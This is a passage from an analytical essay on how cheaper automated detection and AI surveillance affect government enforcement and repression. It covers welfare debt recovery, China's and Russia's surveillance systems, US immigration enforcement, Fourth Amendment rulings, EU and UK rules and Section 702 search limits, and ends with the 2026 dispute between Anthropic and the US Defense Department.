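| Cost of checks, notices and disputes | $300,000 | $125,000 | $233,000 |
| Left for the agency | –$100,000 | $475,000 | $7,000 |

When disputing is hard, two-thirds of the money comes from people who owe nothing. This can happen without anyone at the agency intending it, as long as managers judge the programme by how much it collects. When disputing is easy, nearly all the gain from skipping checks disappears, because the agency ends up paying for them anyway.

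People may pay even when they are sure they would win. Someone who would lose $600 in wages fighting a $500 demand is better off paying it. AI may make it cheaper to write an appeal, but it can't obtain a payslip from an employer that has closed. Governments may not keep the money they collect this way, however. After Robodebt, the government eventually had to return the money and pay compensation.

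### Real fraud and unclaimed money

Automated checks are still useful because some people do cheat. Michigan paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent unemployment claims during the pandemic, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*, although about 97 percent of the money was federal. An agency checking each claim by hand would struggle to stop fraud on this scale. In Australia, however, the Royal Commission found that welfare fraud was tiny.

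Honest people can also be overpaid. After the department properly recalculated the debts of people in the Australian settlement, some were found to owe as much as it had collected or more. The old system used the same comparison of records to find such cases, but officers looked for evidence before demanding money.

The same comparisons can find people who are owed money. Someone who overestimates their earnings may receive too little benefit, and the tax office's figures would show it. Belgium uses government records to give most eligible households a reduced energy tariff without an application. Mistakes in such a scheme usually cost the state money, while a government that automates only debt collection makes recipients pay for its mistakes.

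Britain's Department for Work and Pensions now uses machine learning, software that learns patterns from past cases, to flag possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. An internal assessment in 2024, reported by the Guardian, found significant differences in how the model treated people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department considered it reasonable to use the model because staff made the final decision on each flagged request.

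British law requires the Department for Work and Pensions to consider its effect on groups protected by equality law, and data protection law restricts important decisions made by software alone. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the department require banks to identify accounts that receive certain benefits but seem to break the rules, for example by holding more than the £16,000 in savings that Universal Credit allows. Banks may not pass on details of what people spend. Ministers said that a match would not count as proof of fraud and that a person would decide whether to change anyone's benefit. A flag can still delay a payment while an official investigates, which is serious for someone who has asked for an advance because they have nothing to live on.

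## Whether cheaper surveillance leads governments to repress more

A ruler who fears an uprising may respond to cheap detection very differently from a city that fines drivers. A city gains little from catching its last few speeders, and angry drivers can vote the council out. The entire threat to a ruler may come from a handful of organisers, and the people under surveillance usually cannot remove the government. China's central government limits local traffic-camera fines but not the surveillance of its critics.

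Governments repress people when they use coercion to protect their own power. They can repress a protest that has already started or stop opponents from organising one, which is called preventive repression. Preventive repression depends on knowing who the opponents are, so cheaper surveillance should affect it most.

### The risk of relying on a secret police

A ruler who relies on a secret police force gives up more than its payroll, because the ruler cannot fully check what its officers do. Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, model a ruler who hires a security agency to stop opponents from organising. The agency can enrich itself through what they call politics, using its influence to take part of what the ruler gains from holding power, or through what they call corruption, making money in ways that do not reduce the ruler's share.

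Dragu and Przeworski find that the ruler and the security agency both do better, and the ruler is more likely to stay in power, when the agency can engage in politics but not corruption. Roughly, officers have more reason to protect the ruler and look for opponents when their rewards depend on the ruler than when they can live on bribes.

The model suggests a second way software could make repression cheaper, though it is not about technology. Software doesn't take bribes or demand a share of power, although the people who run it can. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) similarly argues that digital surveillance needs fewer human agents, so a dictator depends less on a large bureaucracy that might turn against the regime.

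Opponents also benefit from technology, since phones and social media make it easier to organise. Dragu and Lupu (2023), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model both effects together. They conclude that innovation leads governments to commit more abuses to prevent opposition, and makes prevention more likely to succeed.

### From buying off the public to jailing organisers

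Xu argues that because people who hate a regime hide it, the police cannot tell determined opponents from people with mild complaints. So the dictator spends money on things everyone can use, such as clinics and farm support, which doesn't win over the determined opponents but keeps moderate people from joining them. Once surveillance can identify the determined opponents, jailing them becomes cheaper than pleasing everybody else.

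Suppose a county has 100 people who would organise protests and 100,000 who might join them, and protests fail if fewer than 50 organisers are free. The police can identify only 20 organisers, too few to prevent protests by jailing them, so the county spends $10 on each of the 100,000, or $1 million, to keep them content. Cameras and phone monitoring then let the police identify 70. The county jails them at $5,000 each, or $350,000, and ends the $1 million programme. The government has saved money, but 70 people are in prison and the 100,000 have lost a benefit, even though nobody protested before or after.

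Xu tested the idea on the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that China built in phases. The first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the trip. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared changes in spending between counties in the two groups. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in waves completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. For this phase, Xu compared the number of political prisoners.

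| | Counties with the system, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Public security spending | 4 to 12 percent higher |
| Recorded political prisoners | About 0.1 more per county per year, against an average of 0.13 |
| Welfare spending | About 31 million yuan lower per county |
| Agriculture spending | About 10 million yuan lower per county |
| Hospital beds | 2.4 percent fewer |

Spending was rising almost everywhere, so the lower figures mean that it grew more slowly in these counties. The combined shortfall in welfare, education and farming was about 60 percent larger than the gain in security spending, so that gain alone cannot explain it. The change in education spending on its own was not significant.

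The number of recorded political prisoners nearly doubled in the pilot counties, but the increase was only 0.1 per county per year, or about 60 across all 660. The prisoner list, which a US congressional commission compiles from human rights groups' reports, had only 4,531 usable entries for 2006 to 2017 and must miss many cases. These gaps would bias the result only if they changed differently in the pilot counties than elsewhere, which could happen if the cameras also drew more attention to arrests there.

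Security spending is a weaker measure of repression than the prisoner figures, because it also pays for ordinary policing. In *Strength in Numbers?*, Dragu and Gieczewski (2024) show with a model that a government can spend more on its security services yet have less capacity to repress, if corruption wastes the money. By 2017, the prisoner figures for pilot and other counties had converged again. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide.

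Governments can also punish the opponents they identify without arresting them. Xu cites Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez's government distributed a searchable list of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office. Economists found that people on the list lost about 5 percent of their earnings.

### Protests and facial recognition purchases

The Golden Shield began as databases and ordinary cameras. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studies the facial recognition that Chinese police bought afterwards. It matches 9,267 protests, public demands and threats reported in the news from 2014 to 2020 with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts, about 28,000 of them between public security agencies and facial recognition firms.

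Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest in their area. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest was followed by a 0.2-standard-deviation increase in purchases. Economic growth could cause both, so Beraja and colleagues made a second estimate using only unrest that the weather helped to cause. Thunder and rain affect whether a crowd gathers on a particular day, but by themselves they did not predict police purchases. This second estimate was almost twice as large.

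Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so the researchers could not test whether it worked by counting later protests. They looked instead at what happened when the weather favoured unrest. In places with a typical stock of police AI, such weather was followed by more unrest. One standard deviation more AI reduced this effect by about a quarter, and the same increase in AI and cameras combined reduced it by half. Cameras without AI made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other parts of government. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

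Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. London's police have found that facial recognition is useful only with officers beside the cameras. In China the software seems to have replaced some patrols, perhaps because it prevents protests by making people afraid to attend, which requires no officers.

The purchases also improved the technology. Within two years of winning their first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, firms had each produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. Many of these products were for commercial customers, and the firms became about three times as likely to start exporting. Police spending on repression therefore paid for better software, which would make later surveillance cheaper.

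Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. They did not measure arrests, detention or threats, so their results cannot show whether total coercion rose. Fewer protests could mean that police detained organisers in advance or visited people at home, or that people stayed away.

### Counting protests that never happen

The number of arrests is a poor measure of how much a government controls people. Suppose 1,000 people in a city want to protest, and the police keep adding cameras.

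| | Few cameras | More cameras | Cameras everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who protest | 800 | 400 | 20 |
| Share of protesters arrested | 5% | 20% | 90% |
| Arrests | 40 | 80 | 18 |
| People who want to protest but stay at home | 200 | 600 | 980 |

As surveillance gets cheaper, arrests double and then fall below their starting level, while the number of people frightened into silence keeps rising. Arrests follow the hill-shaped curve that Durlauf and Nagin describe for prisons, but here the deterred behaviour is legitimate.

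Ritter and Conrad argue in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* that researchers cannot learn how repressive a government is from how it reacts to protests. If the government represses people in advance, the protests that still happen are an unusual sample and do little to predict how it will respond.

Researchers can measure some of what is missing. *AI-tocracy* uses weather to estimate how much unrest would have occurred under given conditions. Xu has also used experiments, a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 explosion in the port of Tianjin. According to an abstract in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), both digital and in-person surveillance deterred people from taking part in politics. Xu expects digital surveillance to spread without much resistance because it is less intrusive. Fresno's households complained when they were fined, but people have little to complain about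 if they receive no penalty and never see an officer.

The fear that surveillance creates may also wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, find that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and reconsider the risk. A government that relies on cameras to frighten people may therefore have to punish somebody occasionally to keep them afraid.

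### Moscow's cameras

Moscow's police connect street and metro cameras to facial recognition software. *The stalker state* (2023), by OVD-Info, a Russian group that provides legal help to detained protesters, counts 595 cases in which the authorities used facial recognition against dissenters. This is a minimum, since the police have no reason to publish a total. In 141 of these cases, police detained people to stop them from protesting, often on public holidays or when anti-war feeling was high.

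According to court papers, a Sfera operator told a metro officer at 19:44 on 30 September 2022 that a man on the list was walking through a station, and by 19:46 police had stopped him on the platform. The system had been searching for him since 21 September, the day President Putin announced a military call-up. For *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and all but one understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them.

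Some of these detentions ended with a warning and no formal penalty. In September 2022 police took one person to a station because Sfera had identified them as a past rally participant, then reprimanded them and warned against future offences.

In 2019, Russian police arrested Nikolai Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a life-sized cardboard figure of a political prisoner. Officers found a video of it online and used camera footage to trace his movements. The European Court of Human Rights (2023) held that using facial recognition against him violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia no longer complies with the court, and its own judges offer little protection. Reuters found that about 90 percent of 153 appeals in cases that relied on surveillance evidence failed.

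The police later used the cameras to find men avoiding military service. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) cites reports of at least seven men detained in about a month. By 2025 the police also seem to have been using the cameras to find men who were legally contesting conscription. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) describes a 19-year-old whom police took from the metro to a conscription centre, where they were reportedly holding about 20 others in similar circumstances. This account comes from a rights group that represents him.

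Police have also targeted migrants. Radio Azattyk's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов* reports that Russia's Interior Ministry credited its "newest technology" with the detention of about 140 foreigners in the Moscow metro. As in Manchester, scanning for a longer list of people costs the police almost nothing extra.

Across Russia as a whole, by contrast, arrests at protests in 2025 fell to a third of the 2024 number, the lowest of any year of the war, according to OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026). But courts convicted about three times as many people in political cases as before the war, and the average sentence had grown from six years in 2021 to eight. If those averages applied to all the convictions, the courts handed out about four times as many years in prison as before the war. Memorial, another Russian rights group, calls 2025 a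 further escalation in *Making Political Repression Visible*. Cameras are only part of the cause, since Russia also passed harsh wartime laws against criticising the army.

### Xinjiang's policing platform

The largest known use of surveillance software for repression is in Xinjiang, a region in western China that is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras and phones with information officials collect during home visits, and flags people for investigation. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's phone app. The app prompted officers to investigate people who used too much electricity, stopped using a smartphone or avoided their own front door.

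A leaked government bulletin gives the best count of what followed. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps, which China has described as vocational education and training centres, and criminally detained another 706. In total, about two-thirds of the people flagged were detained. Outside estimates of the total number held in the camps are around a million or more.

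Ordinary criminal arrests in Xinjiang also rose, from about 27,000 in 2016 to 228,000 in 2017, according to the group Chinese Human Rights Defenders. The region had 1.5 percent of China's population and about a fifth of its arrests. Most camp detainees never went before a court, so these figures do not include them.

In Becker's model, better detection can reduce punishment because people stop offending. That could not happen here on any significant scale. Officials detained some people for past acts that had been legal, such as travel abroad or religious study, which they could not go back and avoid. Others could not have known which habits the software treated as suspicious.

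Only part of Xinjiang's surveillance system was cheap, because it also relied on large numbers of people. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that the region advertised about 90,000 security jobs in the year to mid-2017, and the government sent more than a million officials to stay with local families. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes a similar combination of digital technology and neighbourhood organisations elsewhere in China. The campaign in Xinjiang began after a new Communist Party secretary took over in August 2016, so the decision to carry out mass detentions was political. Software flagged people for officials to investigate, at a pace that would have been hard to reach with paper files.

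### Immigration arrests in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports immigrants inside the country. Unlike Russia or China, the United States holds competitive elections, but most of the people ICE arrests cannot vote in them. ICE's arrests and detentions rose steeply in 2025, while it was acquiring new AI tools.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses Mobile Fortify, an app that lets an officer photograph someone's face and search government databases for a name. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that the authorities had used it more than 100,000 times. The software company Palantir received about $30 million in 2025 to build ImmigrationOS, a system for selecting and tracking people to deport. Another Palantir tool, ELITE, shows possible targets on a map and scores how likely each address is to be correct, according to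 the news site 404 Media. Local police have also searched licence plate camera records for ICE.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ICE arrests per day | About 310 (fiscal year 2024) | About 820 (20 January to 15 October 2025) |
| People in immigration detention | About 40,000 (January 2025) | About 70,000 (January 2026) |
| ICE officers and agents | About 10,000 (January 2025) | About 22,000 (January 2026) |
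| Local police agreements to help ICE | 135 (January 2025) | More than 1,000 (autumn 2025) |

Policy and money explain most of this. In May 2025 a senior White House adviser, Stephen Miller, called for at least 3,000 arrests a day. The administration dropped rules that prioritized people with serious criminal records, and it moved agents from other federal agencies to immigration work. In July ICE began denying bond hearings to many people who would previously have had a chance of release, which kept them in detention longer. That month Congress gave ICE about $75 billion to spend over several years, including $45 billion for detention. ICE's usual budget was around $10 billion a year.

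The timing also suggests that the tools were not the main cause. Arrests had already passed 1,000 a day in June 2025, before most of the new officers had started and before the first version of ImmigrationOS was due. Stronger evidence comes from fiscal year 2009, when ICE made 297,898 arrests, or about 816 a day, almost exactly the pace of 2025. Many of those people were already in local jails, where they were easier to arrest than people living at home.

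The tools could matter more for finding people at home or at work, but record-matching there has worked less well than its scale suggests. In 2025, ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of 1.28 million people and received about 47,000 matches. A federal judge blocked further sharing that November.

Software also costs much less than detention. At about $150 a night, holding 70,000 people costs more than $10 million a day, so the ImmigrationOS contract would have paid for about three days of detention. Better software could help ICE find more people, but without the money from Congress, ICE would have had nowhere to hold them.

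Administrative records may outlast any one policy. People give the tax authority their addresses to pay tax, but a later government can decide to use those addresses for other purposes. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including the platform in Xinjiang, Sfera, London's facial recognition vans and Flock's licence plate readers. They found that under both democratic and authoritarian governments, police used centralised administrative data and gaps in the rules failed to deter misuse.

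### Repression without AI

Governments have repressed people on a huge scale without cheap surveillance. In 1937 the Soviet leadership gave each region quotas of people to shoot or imprison, and the secret police executed about 680,000 people in two years. East Germany paid for its secret police, the Stasi, despite the enormous expense. In 1989 the Stasi had roughly 90,000 staff and 180,000 informers, or about one for every 60 people in the country.

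Poor information may even have made some of this violence worse, because a government that cannot tell who its opponents are may attack whole groups. Xu cites Martin Dimitrov and Joseph Sassoon's comparison of Bulgaria and Iraq under dictatorship. In Bulgaria, surveillance and targeted repression replaced mass repression because the security service had gathered detailed information about individuals. Work on Guatemala suggests another reason for restraint, as police could destroy opposition groups by breaking up secret organising, but attacks on open protests provoked more dissent.

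On this view, better surveillance could mean that fewer people go to prison or die. A person living under such a government might reasonably prefer it to terror by quota. They would still be worse off than under a government that couldn't find its critics and had to keep the public content, which is the comparison Xu makes.

How much repression narrows with better information depends on what the government wants. A government that fears a few organisers can target them and leave most other people alone. In Xinjiang the authorities wanted to change how a whole population lived, so more information gave them more people to detain. Moscow's police have both kinds of aim. They can pick one man out of a metro crowd within two minutes, but on 7 November 2026 they sent ten vans to a park in the city centre and detained what witnesses called "anyone and everyone". Meduza's *Moscow police call a weekend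 sweep of hundreds of young people* (2026) gives the number detained as 150 to 200, with some reports of 300. Some of those detained said officers pressed them to sign army contracts, which did not require knowing who anyone was.

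## Which safeguards can do what high cost used to do

Moscow's police needed no information about anyone to sweep a park, so limits on surveillance would not have stopped them. Such limits may do more where governments still answer to courts, legislators and voters, but they would have to do what high cost did, which was to hold back every agency, including those that wanted to do more, and push police towards serious cases. To do that, a rule has to reduce the number of people the state watches or punishes while still letting police catch dangerous people. It also has to stay in force when a government wants to get rid of it.

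### Judges who adjust to new tools

American judges have often tightened the rules when police acquired better tools. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, explains the pattern by imagining a "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. Police can watch people in the street, question witnesses, search by hand and arrest suspects, and the Fourth Amendment balances their power against everyone else's privacy. Each new tool disturbs that balance, and the Supreme Court tends to restore it by tightening the rules when a tool makes evidence much easier to get and loosening them when a tool helps criminals hide evidence.

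The theory can explain some odd-looking rules. Police need a warrant to search a house but usually not a car, because a suspect can drive away with the evidence. They also need one to point a heat sensor at a house, because the sensor can reveal what police once had to go inside to learn. Bankston and Soltani's tenfold test was an attempt to quantify this kind of shift. But the adjustment works in both directions, so when suspects encrypt messages, judges have a reason to allow the police more power.

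Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objects that Kerr's theory of equilibrium adjustment doesn't specify which balance judges should restore. In the heat-sensor case, as Kerr describes it, the majority compared the device with what police could do in colonial times. The dissenters compared it with modern methods, such as drug-sniffing dogs, and reached the opposite result. Slobogin also points out that Kerr's account would have fitted either outcome in the GPS tracking case then before the Court. He calls the theory originalism in disguise, meaning that it ties modern law to the eighteenth century. In *Defending Equilibrium Adjustment*, on the Volokh Conspiracy, Kerr replies that he wants to maintain the status quo and is not an originalist.

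### Carpenter and Chatrie

Police investigating robberies obtained Timothy Carpenter's phone location records without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining a week of these records was a search, which generally requires a warrant. The majority quoted Justice Alito's remark in an earlier case, *Jones*, that following someone for a long time had been difficult and costly, and therefore rare. Phone records let police do this with "just the click of a button", and also trace the past movements of people who were not suspects at the time. The majority did not decide whether police could obtain less than a week of records without a warrant.

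That question came back because of a robbery on 20 May 2019, when a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police could not identify him from witnesses or security cameras, but he had seemed to be talking on a phone, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone that was in a particular area at a particular time. Theirs covered a 150-metre radius for one hour. Google gave them anonymous records for 19 phones. Officers picked nine of these and received two hours of movements for each, then picked three and received the users' names, including Okello Chatrie's.

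In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held, six to three, that police had carried out a search by obtaining location data. The government had argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, replied that Google's Location History service logged a phone about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Police could choose any hours from the whole record afterwards, so taking only two did little to limit their power.

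Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but on the ground that the records were Chatrie's own property. He asked why tracking Chatrie by phone for an hour or two should invade his privacy when an officer could lawfully tail him for just as long. Anyone who wants the law to make up for the falling cost of surveillance has to answer that question. The majority's reasoning suggests that the difference lies in whom the police could follow. An officer would have had to single Chatrie out before tailing him, because no police force could have tailed everyone near the credit union in case one turned out to be a robber.

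The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor thought the warrant's later steps were clearly unlawful because they let officers choose whose movements and names to ask for. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19 phones and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Chatrie will probably gain nothing, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). American courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant turns out to be defective.

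The case also supports Slobogin's objection. Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, applied his own theory and concluded that there had probably been no search. He argued that users had chosen to turn Location History on and that the service had not shifted investigative power very much. The majority disagreed, yet Kerr considers his approach the Court's "adopted methodology", according to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*. Unlike the cost of a team of cars, the protection his theory offers depends on who the judges are. If the person who devised the theory can misjudge how the Court will apply it, police and the public will struggle to predict what the next ruling will protect.

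Courts are also slow. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, so police had used the technique for ten years by the time the justices ruled. Kerr thinks courts should be slow, because an early ruling on a technology that is still changing is likely to be wrong.

### What slowed geofence warrants

Police sent Google 982 geofence warrants in 2018, 8,396 in 2019 and 11,554 in 2020, according to Techdirt's *Google Report Shows 'Reverse Warrants' Are Swiftly Becoming Law Enforcement's Go-To Investigative Tool* (2021). State and local authorities sent about 96 percent of them. At times, geofence warrants made up a quarter of all the American warrants Google received.

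These requests were already warrants, so the safeguard the justices insisted on in 2026 was in place while the number rose nearly twelvefold in two years. Getting a warrant takes an officer some paperwork, and a single one can cover thousands of people. Google (2026) described several to the Supreme Court. One in Albuquerque covered more than 3,000 users, over a thousand of whom were attending a funeral service. The main suspect was not among those users because he had never turned on Location History. Another warrant covered nearly all of Aspen, Colorado, for three hours.

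Google began objecting to warrants it considered too broad after a trial judge found the one in Chatrie's case unconstitutional. It has objected to more than 3,000 since 2022, and in over 2,500 cases the police never replied, apparently because they did not think the search was worth arguing for. Having to justify a request therefore had some of the effect that expense used to have, and it stopped far more searches than the judges who signed the warrants had.

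In December 2023 Google announced that it would keep location histories on users' own phones, and by July 2025 it had deleted or moved all the histories on its servers. It can no longer answer a geofence warrant for this data, however good the reasons. In a case like the Midlothian robbery, police would lack the lead that identified Chatrie, although Kerr questions in his brief how often the technique works.

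Police can also get data from other sources. NC Criminal Law notes that many apps, including the Starbucks app, still collect users' locations. AT&T's searches for every phone near a cell tower have multiplied since 2019, and some may replace requests that police would once have sent to Google. The law is also unsettled on keyword warrants, which demand the names of everyone who searched for a particular term.

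Google is unelected, yet its decisions about storing data affect which robberies police can solve. The Policing Project (2026) at New York University urged the justices to rule in a way that would encourage legislators to limit data surveillance. Legislators could allow geofence searches for armed robbery and forbid them for shoplifting, whereas Google's change of storage affects investigations of both.

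### Laws on live facial recognition

The European Union has tried to draw such distinctions in its AI Act, which has restricted live facial recognition since 2 February 2025. Police may use it in public places to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry maximum sentences of at least four years. National law must first permit its use, and a court or independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police can start immediately and apply within 24 hours.

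These rules restrict identification, and they would shorten London's watchlist considerably. Officers could still use the cameras to look for a rape suspect, but not to find somebody who had missed a court date over a minor theft, or to check whether registered sex offenders were obeying court conditions. Such checks have caught several offenders in breach in London, so with a shorter list police would miss some breaches.

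Few police forces in the EU used live facial recognition regularly before the Act, so there is little evidence of how many scans it has prevented. The Act also has large gaps. It does not cover national security, and it sets looser rules for comparing recorded footage with photographs later, as Moscow's police did to trace Nikolai Glukhin. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those looser rules from August 2026 until as late as December 2027.

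Hungary showed that the AI Act might do little to restrain a hostile government. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let police ban Budapest's Pride march and use facial recognition to identify attendees. Lawyers disagreed about whether this would break the Act, partly because the answer depends on how quickly police match the faces. More than 100,000 people marched anyway that June. Police later said they would not penalise the marchers, who were probably protected more by the size of the crowd than by the Act.

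Britain has no law written specifically for facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. Forces tightened their policies and now scan millions of faces a year. The government opened a consultation on a dedicated law in December 2025. The following month it announced that the number of camera vans would rise from 10 to 50, so the police are likely to rely heavily on the technology before any new law can restrict it.

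### Searches of Section 702 data

The best evidence that rules can reduce cheap surveillance comes from FBI searches of messages collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. These include messages exchanged with Americans, and FBI staff can search them using an American's name, phone number or email address. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes yearly counts of these searches.

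| | FBI searches for Americans (year to November) | Foreigners targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 232,432 |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 246,073 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 268,590 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 291,824 |

Until 2021, FBI software included Section 702 data by default when staff with access to it looked somebody up. That year the FBI began requiring staff to choose to include the data, get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches, and give a written reason before anyone read the results. In 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American, and banned nearly all searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

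FBI searches fell by 96 percent in the first year. Part of the drop is due to a single investigation into foreign hackers, which accounted for about 1.9 million of the searches in 2021. Without it, the number would still have fallen by nearly nine-tenths. Running a search cost almost nothing before and after, and the agencies were collecting from more foreigners every year. The FBI had added a little human effort to a step that computers had made effortless, which is roughly what Hartzog and colleagues recommend.

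Not all of the searches that disappeared were routine and harmless. A court opinion released in 2023 described one batch that covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Some useful searches must have disappeared too, but outsiders cannot tell how many because the results are classified.

The counts also depend on what the FBI treats as a search. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2025 that staff had used a separate filtering tool to pick out particular people's messages, and that the FBI had not recorded this as searching. The real fall was therefore smaller than the table shows, though probably still very large. The FBI could also reverse the changes it made on its own authority, but removing the approvals that Congress required would take a new law.

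### Caps, expiry dates and smaller fines

A cap on the number of cameras limits detection and clearly affects how many tickets are issued. New York's speed camera tickets stayed roughly level until the legislature raised its cap on the number of school zones with cameras, then more than tripled in a year. But a cap is crude, because it leaves dangerous streets without cameras and doesn't limit how many people each camera catches.

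Expiry dates force legislators to vote again, but they don't necessarily lead them to limit enforcement. New York City's authority to use speed cameras lapsed in July 2018 because the state senate had not renewed it, but the governor restored the programme by emergency order in August, before schools reopened. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, each time after long debate. The 2024 renewal included the new approval rules because opponents could threaten to let the programme end. Expiry dates seem to work mainly by giving critics something to bargain with.

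Cutting fines as detection improves lowers the total burden without making enforcement any rarer. New York's $50 ticket kept the burden on drivers far below what police fines would have produced. Small fines do nothing for privacy, and they may help mass enforcement persist by making it easier to tolerate. In Fresno, however, households facing a quarter of the standard fine complained almost as often as the rest, which is evidence against smaller fines making enforcement easier to tolerate. A legislature can also raise a fine again whenever it needs money, and by then the cameras will be in place.

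### Where the money goes

A city that keeps its fines has a reason to issue more of them. North Carolina's constitution requires the proceeds of penalties to go to public schools. In 2006 a state appeals court held that this applied to High Point's red-light cameras, so the city had to hand over 90 percent of what it collected. High Point, Charlotte and several other cities ended their camera programmes because what remained would not pay the companies that ran them.

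Separating revenue from enforcement can sharply reduce the number of tickets. In North Carolina, it did so by making the cameras unaffordable, whether or not they were preventing crashes. A less drastic rule would let a city recover its costs and give away only the profit. China similarly bans returning fines to the agencies that impose them, although a ministry can still reward a local government in other ways.

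Financial pressure can also undermine such a rule. In *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (2009), the economists Thomas Garrett and Gary Wagner found that police in North Carolina's counties wrote more traffic tickets in the year after a county's revenue fell. The proceeds went to schools there too, but counties help to pay for schools, so more money from fines leaves them with more to spend on other things. A savings target can have the same effect without fines, as Robodebt showed, because it puts the agency under pressure to find debts wherever the money goes.

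### A person who can say no

European data protection law gives people a right not to face important decisions made by software alone, but governments can make exceptions by law if they include safeguards. Britain loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits more automated decisions if people can contest them and ask for a human to step in.

A right to human review acts on the decision step, and how much it reduces volume depends on what the reviewer has to do. Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week at its peak. If an official had needed ten minutes to approve each one, about 90 full-time staff could have kept up. The average debt was around A$4,000, so their pay would have been a tiny fraction of the money claimed, and requiring only their approval would have restored almost none of the old cost. If officials had needed three hours per case to obtain the person's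 actual payslips, the work would have taken about 1,600 staff, which would have restored much of that cost.

Giving reviewers more time is not enough if they see only the software's conclusion. In Michigan, 44 percent of the fraud findings that investigators had worked on were still wrong. A better rule might require reviewers to record what evidence they looked at, and require the agency to publish how often reviewers overrule the software. A rate close to zero would suggest either that the software is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking, and auditors could find out which by rechecking a sample. These requirements would delay legitimate enforcement, which matters more when an agency is trying to stop a fraudulent payment than when it is collecting an old debt.

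### Suppliers that refuse

Governments buy most of their AI from companies, which can forbid particular uses. Amazon stopped selling its facial recognition software to American police in 2020, but other companies kept selling theirs.

A much larger dispute followed in 2026. The AI company Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department that ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to agree on 26 February. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but pointed out that American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could automatically combine these records, on a huge scale, into a picture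 of anyone's life.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and wanted only to use the model for all lawful purposes. The two positions are closer than they sound, but they differ over what the law permits. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned records that police had demanded from companies, and neither decided whether an agency may buy similar records from a data broker. If agencies may buy them, a contract for "any lawful use" would allow what Amodei described.

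On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night. After criticism, it added a clause against intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

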